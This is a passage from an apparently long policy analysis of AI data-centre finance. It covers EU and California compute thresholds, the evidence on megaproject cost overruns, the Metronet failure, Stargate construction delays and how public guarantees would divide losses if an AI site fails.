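- Operations per second: 25,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹
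- Time to reach the EU threshold: 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days
- Time to reach California's threshold: about 116 days

Any frontier compute site could therefore produce a model that both laws cover, whoever owns the buildings. Under the AI Act, the developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and the "physical infrastructure" it runs on. This last duty means that a European law can affect physical security at a data centre in Louisiana. The landlord has no duty under the Act, but a developer that wants to sell in Europe needs a landlord with good enough security.

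Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by restricting a model's sale and by fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement under SB 53 is much weaker because the penalties are small and the state cannot stop a release.

Neither law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or launches a model, so a dangerous model could be on sale before officials act. Lutnick's letter was faster, but the duties in both laws are public and apply to every developer above the threshold, and companies have time to comply or go to court.

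The AI Act is less useful against a developer that stays out of the European market. A company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and used it only for its own research in America could probably avoid the act altogether. California's SB 53 covers part of that gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

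## Cost overruns and who pays for them

A law that binds AI developers costs a treasury little, whoever owns the data centre, but a government that has guaranteed a site's debts loses money if the site fails. Large projects go over budget so often that any guarantor should plan for overruns.

### How far large projects overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford, has assembled the best-known data on cost overruns. His 2023 book with Dan Gardner drew on more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review in strategy+business. Of these projects, 91.5% ran over budget, over schedule or both, and the mean cost overrun was 62%.

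Flyvbjerg's team measures overruns from the formal decision to build by a parliament, board or other authority. The figures usually leave out interest on loans, so they understate the harm to a project that borrows heavily and finishes late. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024), in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, published averages for 25 types of project, including these:

| Project type | Number of projects | Mean overrun | On or under budget | Overrun above 50% |
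|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 29% | 25% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Thermal power | 189 | 18% | 44% | 13% |
| Electricity transmission | 54 | 5% | 63% | 4% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

Their list has no row for tunnels. Bridges and tunnels overran by 33.8% on average in Flyvbjerg's original set of 258 transport projects, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013). *Different Cost Performance* (2013) put the average for Dutch tunnels at 35%, but based on only eight projects. The Channel Tunnel's overrun was more than twice these averages, while Hinkley Point C's is still below the average for nuclear projects.

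The worst cases are far above these averages. Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) lists overruns of 200% at Denver's airport, 220% on Boston's Big Dig road tunnels and 1,400% at the Sydney Opera House. Montreal took 30 years to pay off the debt from the 1976 Olympics.

A minority of IT projects accounts for the 73% mean overrun. The 18% with overruns above 50% went over budget by 447% on average. That is more than enough to produce the mean, so the other 82% must have come in slightly under budget as a group. A guarantor of one IT project would probably lose nothing, but could lose several times what it expected.

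Other researchers have found a similar ranking for energy. A Boston University team studied 662 projects in 83 countries, the university reported. Nuclear plants carried the highest investment risk and solar farms the lowest, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

### Forecasting from similar projects

Engineers usually estimate a project's cost by adding up the costs of its parts. *Reference-class forecasting* adjusts the estimate to reflect how far costs exceeded estimates in a chosen class of comparable finished projects. The method assumes that things will go wrong about as often as before, so no one has to predict what will go wrong.

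Britain's Department for Transport was an early user. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives the uplifts for railways: 40% for a department that accepts a 50% risk of exceeding its budget, and 68% for one that accepts a 10% risk. For a railway that engineers price at £10 billion:

- Budget with a 50% risk of overrun: £10 billion × 1.40 = £14 billion
- Budget with a 10% risk of overrun: £10 billion × 1.68 = £16.8 billion

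Olympic organisers typically set aside 10–15% for unexpected costs. Budzier and Flyvbjerg calculated that organisers would need 118% to have an even chance of staying within budget.

A finance ministry could use the same method before guaranteeing an AI site. The hard part would be choosing which past projects to compare it with, because a new kind of project has no record of its own.

### The dispute over the data

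Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked Flyvbjerg's early work. They argued that measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build inflates them, and that the budget at the signing of the construction contract is the better starting point. They said his sample of 258 projects was unrepresentative. They also rejected his explanation that overruns happen because forecasters are either too optimistic or deliberately misleading.

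Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right starting point depends on the question. The contract budget is suitable for judging a builder, and the earlier budget for judging whether politicians had good information when they approved the project. The team had already said in 2002 that the sample was unrepresentative. They thought it understated overruns because managers of badly run projects are less likely to release their figures. They also pointed out that Love's own study of 58 Australian projects found overruns in 95% of them.

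Flyvbjerg's team has the better argument about the starting point, at least for a government deciding whether to support a project. Its claim that larger datasets have confirmed the original results is weaker. In the 2002 study, 86% of transport projects overran, compared with 71% of rail projects and 58% of road projects in the 2024 figures. The mean overrun for rail also fell from 44.7% to 34%. Outsiders can't check much of the data, because the organisations that supply it often insist on confidentiality.

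The causes of overruns are still disputed. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued that the evidence for the optimism explanation does not withstand scrutiny. A guarantor can use the averages without resolving this dispute, because it owes lenders the same amount whether the forecaster was dishonest or unlucky. The cause matters more for prevention. Freezing the design early helps if late changes are to blame, but it does not correct a dishonest estimate.

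### Committed before the decision

Even the budget at the formal decision may not show how badly informed a government was when it committed to a project, because it may have committed earlier. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) examines two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line from Rotterdam towards Germany and the HSL-South high-speed line towards Belgium. The formal decision to build both came in 1996, but the paper concludes that politicians had passed the point of no return in 1992, when they began the special planning procedure.

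| Railway | Overrun measured from 1996 | Overrun measured from 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | 12.7% | 64.6% |
| HSL-South | 110% | 404% |

The Betuweroute looks well controlled in the first column and poorly controlled in the second because the columns use different estimates. The first compares the final cost of €4.66 billion with the 1996 estimate of €4.1 billion, and the second compares it with the 1992 estimate of about €2.8 billion. By 1996, ministers had signed an agreement with Germany and would have lost face by withdrawing. They had also never seriously examined alternatives such as moving more freight by barge.

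Counting on private finance made this worse. The Dutch government had planned on private money for the Betuweroute, and some politicians supported the line on that condition. When the money could not be raised, the project was too far along to abandon. The plan for HSL-South also relied on private investors to pay half. Cantarelli and colleagues traced that figure more to the transport ministry's ambition than to investors' demands.

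Two railways in one country cannot show how common this is, and deciding when a project became irreversible takes some hindsight. But the mechanism would work just as well for data centres. A minister who announces a privately financed AI campus, signs an agreement with a foreign partner and orders the power lines may find it very hard to refuse if the investors later ask for public money.

### Metronet

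The London Underground contracts are the clearest example of a government guaranteeing private debt and then leaving others to monitor the costs. In the late 1990s, ministers worried about London Underground's record on big projects, after two line upgrades had overrun by more than 30%. They decided that it should keep running the trains while private companies rebuilt the track, stations and signals under 30-year contracts. Metronet, a consortium, won two of the three contracts, which began in April 2003. It expected to spend £8.7 billion in the first seven and a half years.

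Metronet had £350 million from its shareholders and could borrow up to £2.65 billion. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, guaranteed 95% of the borrowing. The national transport department gave no formal guarantee, but assured lenders that it would not stand by if London Underground could not meet its obligations.

The National Audit Office's *The failure of Metronet* (2009) blamed the collapse mainly on how the company was run. Its five shareholders, including the builder Balfour Beatty and the train maker Bombardier, were also its main suppliers. They had £350 million at risk as owners but could earn money as contractors. Many decisions needed all five to agree, and the suppliers knew more about costs than Metronet's managers did.

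Metronet's contracts gave the company little reason to economise. Each of its two operating companies had to absorb the first £50 million of justified extra costs, and the public would pay the rest. The combined £100 million was about 1% of planned spending. An independent official, the PPP Arbiter, decided which costs were justified, but usually only when one of the parties asked.

Nobody had good figures. The specification for modernising a station was only 600 words long, so Metronet and London Underground argued constantly about what it included. London Underground did not have a breakdown of the station budget. In March 2005 it agreed, along with the lenders, to let Metronet skip the Arbiter's first annual review, partly because it feared that poor data would lead him to approve extra costs. The forecasts then deteriorated quickly:

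| Date | Metronet's forecast of extra spending to 2010 |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | £62 million |
| February 2006 | £1.2 billion |
| March 2007 | £1.8 billion |

In the year after the February 2006 forecast, Metronet spent another £1.1 billion on the network, about a tenth of which was wasted. It finally asked the Arbiter for a full review in June 2007, and requested £551 million to keep one of its two companies going in the meantime. He provisionally allowed £121 million. Two days later, on 18 July, both companies went into administration, a form of insolvency.

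#### Why the lenders didn't stop it

Ministers expected the banks to monitor Metronet to protect their loans. But the banks lent £627 million, and the guarantee left only £31 million of it at risk. The National Audit Office estimated that the banks earned about £30 million in fees and interest margins, before their own costs, so they nearly broke even although Metronet went bust. Investors in Metronet's £1.1 billion of bonds had full insurance as well as the guarantee.

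The banks accordingly watched how fast Metronet spent money but did not closely compare this with how much work it had finished. Between October 2006 and March 2007, they let it borrow another £322 million, even though this would take it past a spending limit in the loan agreements. They eventually stopped lending with about £1 billion still undrawn, so the public did not have to guarantee that amount as well.

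MPs on the Public Accounts Committee concluded that the 95% assurance had undermined the department's plan to rely on lenders, Local Government Lawyer reported. The committee also said that officials had ignored a 2004 warning against a hands-off approach, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on failure of Metronet* (2010). The department carried most of the risk of failure and provided £1 billion a year for the Underground, but it had little control over how the money was spent because it had not signed the contracts and could not attach conditions to the grant.

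#### What taxpayers lost

In February 2008 the department provided £1.7 billion so that London Underground could buy 95% of Metronet's debt, which it would otherwise have repaid over 30 years. Most of this was not a loss, because the public also got the track and stations that the loans had paid for. The National Audit Office therefore compared the public's costs with what an efficient company would have charged for the same work:

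- Public costs: £5,040–5,100 million
- Costs of an efficient company: £4,690–4,870 million
- Loss: £170–410 million

The range is wide because the auditors had to fill gaps in Metronet's data. It covers only direct losses, not the effect on passengers of late and cancelled station work. A guarantee can thus require much more cash than the government eventually loses. A government with little room to borrow might struggle to find £1.7 billion at short notice even if it expected to get most of it back.

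The guarantee was not the only cause of Metronet's failure. Tube Lines, which won the third contract, had to absorb £200 million of extra costs and put its major contracts out to competition. It did not collapse with Metronet. A government that can't avoid giving a guarantee can still choose a company that has more to lose and buys from outside suppliers.

### What AI sites cost and how late they are

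OpenAI has relied on unusually expensive power for its Stargate sites. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* compares them with a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Construction there began at about the same time as at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, estimated from satellite images that New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that. New Carlisle uses grid power, while Abilene's developer, Crusoe, installed its own gas turbines.

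Crusoe opened its first two buildings at Abilene within a year, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. The next two were due in March 2026 but were still not running in June. The site also lost service for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

Crusoe's chief executive told students that its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. A typical building of this kind, ready for chips, costs $9–11 billion. The difference can't be called a cost overrun, because Cleanview had no original estimate to compare Crusoe's figure with. The comparison also makes sites on the grid look cheaper than they are, because they pay for someone else's power plants through their electricity bills.

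OpenAI may have had good reason to pay more. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) puts the usual time to build a data centre at 18 to 36 months, and the time for work on the grid at 5 to 10 years. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values each hour of lost computing at $2.40 per H100 chip, the market rent. A gigawatt could run about 700,000 of these chips, so a year's delay would cost:

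700,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $14.7 billion

On these figures, Crusoe's extra $8–10 billion would pay for itself if it brought the whole site into use about seven or eight months earlier. The time saved would actually have to be greater, since no operator rents out every chip all the time and running the chips costs money. The later buildings at Abilene don't yet seem to have saved that much time.

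Other evidence from 2026 confirms that delays are common, but it does not show that OpenAI is exceptional. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that up to half of the capacity due that year could be late. A column, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026), blamed slow permits and shortages of equipment and labour. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, the Financial Times reported in October that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, been withdrawn or failed to win approval during the year.

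Anthropic has had trouble with suppliers too. The same report described doubts about its $45 billion contract with Nscale, the British company behind Stargate UK. Anthropic might be able to cancel if Nscale could not finance its West Virginia site or missed the delivery date. Cleanview's headline comparison is therefore better evidence about New Carlisle and Abilene than about the two AI companies.

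Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, were already trading at prices that implied a serious risk of default. A guarantor would have to account for that risk even if demand for AI kept growing.

### Which projects is an AI site like?

Budzier and Flyvbjerg's list has no row for data centres, which might seem to belong with ordinary buildings. On average, buildings overran by 52% and thermal power plants by 18%, although one might expect buildings to be safer because builders can repeat them. Many of the buildings in such a class were probably one-off designs, whereas a data-centre campus consists of almost identical halls.

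Flyvbjerg and Gardner advise dividing big projects into small, repeatable parts so that workers improve each time. Repetition has not guaranteed improvement at Abilene, where Crusoe was slower on its third and fourth buildings than on its first two.

Cost overruns on power supply depend heavily on the technology. Crusoe's turbines derive from aircraft engines, and another Stargate site is due to run on 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which businesses had mostly used at a few megawatts. The 18% average overrun for thermal plants is probably too low for equipment that nobody has used at this scale. The overrun is likely to be closer to 120% for a site that waits for its own new reactor.

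The parts may also fail to work together. *Lessons developers can apply as data centres enter their major project era*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, warns that the greatest risks often lie between contractors' packages of work and appear only when the owner tests the whole system. Abilene's winter failures would fit that description. IT projects have similar integration problems, but most differ too much from a construction site for their 73% average overrun to be a good guide.

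A better forecast would treat the parts separately. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the full cost of a 1-gigawatt AI data centre at $35–60 billion. Suppose a site costs $40 billion, of which $10 billion is for the building and its power equipment and $30 billion is for chips and networks. If the building overran by the average 52% and the chips arrived at the agreed price, then:

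- Extra cost: $10 billion × 0.52 = $5.2 billion
- Overrun on the whole site: $5.2 billion ÷ $40 billion = 13%

The chips also create a financial risk separate from cost overruns. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data centre's economic life could be shorter than its loan repayment period. A tunnel that costs twice its budget can still carry trains a century later, but if a site's $30 billion of chips lose their value over five years, the loss averages $6 billion a year, even if construction finishes on budget. The buildings and power connections would last longer, much as fibre networks from the 1990s telecoms boom remained useful after their owners went bankrupt.

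### The argument over a federal guarantee

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance AI infrastructure. She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more for each dollar of its own money. Later that day she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

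David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories.

OpenAI had, however, asked for other public help in a letter to the White House on 27 October. It proposed extending a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, and suggested grants, loans or guarantees for companies that make grid equipment. A guarantee to a transformer factory exposes taxpayers to much less risk than one to a data centre, because the factory can sell to other customers if an AI company fails. The guarantee still helps the AI company by shifting some of its suppliers' risk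 to the public.

Altman also suggested that governments might build and own computing infrastructure, or buy large amounts of computing time and decide how to use it. He thought cheaper public finance could make sense in that case, with the profits going to the government. The public would get much more for its money that way than by guaranteeing OpenAI's debts.

The federal government does not appear to have guaranteed any AI developer's data-centre debt since then, but it has lent money for power supply. Later that November, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. The July 2025 order on data centres still allows agencies to offer loans and guarantees to large projects, so the refusal was a statement of policy that a later official could reverse without a new law.

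Private companies have taken on some of the financial risk, as Google did when it backed the rent at River Bend. This is better for taxpayers, and a company that understands the business may watch the project more closely than a ministry would. Google could also find another use for the machines.

Sacks's argument works well if one badly run company fails, but it is less convincing if a fall in demand hits every developer at once, because the surviving companies might not want the empty data centres. In that case, lenders may expect the government to step in, whatever it said in 2025. Britain's transport department never formally guaranteed Metronet's debts either, but it paid £1.7 billion when the company failed.

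### A $40 billion site that fails

Suppose a project company plans a $40 billion site and borrows 80% of the money. Costs overrun by 50%, far more than the 13% forecast above, and the company funds the extra in the same proportions. It has then spent $60 billion, with $48 billion from lenders and $12 billion from shareholders. It defaults, and the site sells for $24 billion because the chips have aged and there are few buyers.

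The total loss is $36 billion. What the government promised determines who bears it:

| Public promise | Shareholders lose | Lenders lose | Government loses | Government must first pay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12bn | $24bn | $0 | $0 |
| Guarantee of 95% of all loans | $12bn | $1.2bn | $22.8bn | $45.6bn |
| Guarantee of 95% of the original $32bn only | $12bn | $8.8bn | $15.2bn | $30.4bn |
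| Purchase of computing time, paid on delivery | $12bn | $24bn | $0 | $0 |

The calculation assumes that all lenders rank equally, that the guarantor takes over the claims it has paid, and that the buyer of the site pays nothing extra for a public contract.

**With no guarantee,** the lenders would lose half of their money if the company failed, so they have a strong reason to send their own engineers to check the site. They might refuse to lend the extra $16 billion as costs rise, and the company would then fail earlier, with smaller losses. The government can let it fail. If the new owner wants a faster permit or public customers, officials can ask for security inspections or model testing in return. But officials have no contract to rely on, and local politicians may press them to save the jobs anyway.

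If a guarantee covers 95% of all loans, the lenders lose 2.5% of their money, and fees might cover much of that loss. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that public support for AI infrastructure should come with conditions on access and rules about who pays for related works. Before committing, a guarantor could add a security standard and require the AI developer to sign the agreement too.

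Once the money is spent, the guarantee works against the government. If the company says it will collapse without another $1 billion, officials must weigh that against a $45.6 billion bill, and will be tempted to pay the $1 billion. A safety regulator who wants to close the site for three months faces the same problem, because the lost rent could cause a default. After a default, the government becomes the main creditor and can influence who buys the site, but it could have written that influence into the guarantee instead of paying so much for it.

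Limiting the guarantee to the original loans helps, because anyone who lends for the overrun then risks their own money. Transport for London tried something similar in June 2007, when it warned Metronet that new debt might not be covered, but the warning came less than three weeks before the company failed and would have been more useful in 2003. A government could also make lenders bear the first $5 billion of any loss, which would cut its own loss in this example to $19 billion.

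**With a purchase commitment,** the government's loss if the site fails depends on when it has to pay. If it pays only on delivery, as the EU plans to do, it loses computing time but no money. Until the site fails, it can also withhold payment, as any customer can.

Lenders will want a stronger promise, and may ask the government to pay a fixed amount every year whether or not the site works. On those terms, a ten-year contract at $4 billion a year would commit the government to $40 billion and would in effect be a guarantee. Before recording the deal as a purchase of computing time, a finance ministry should therefore check whether it would still have to pay if the site never opened.
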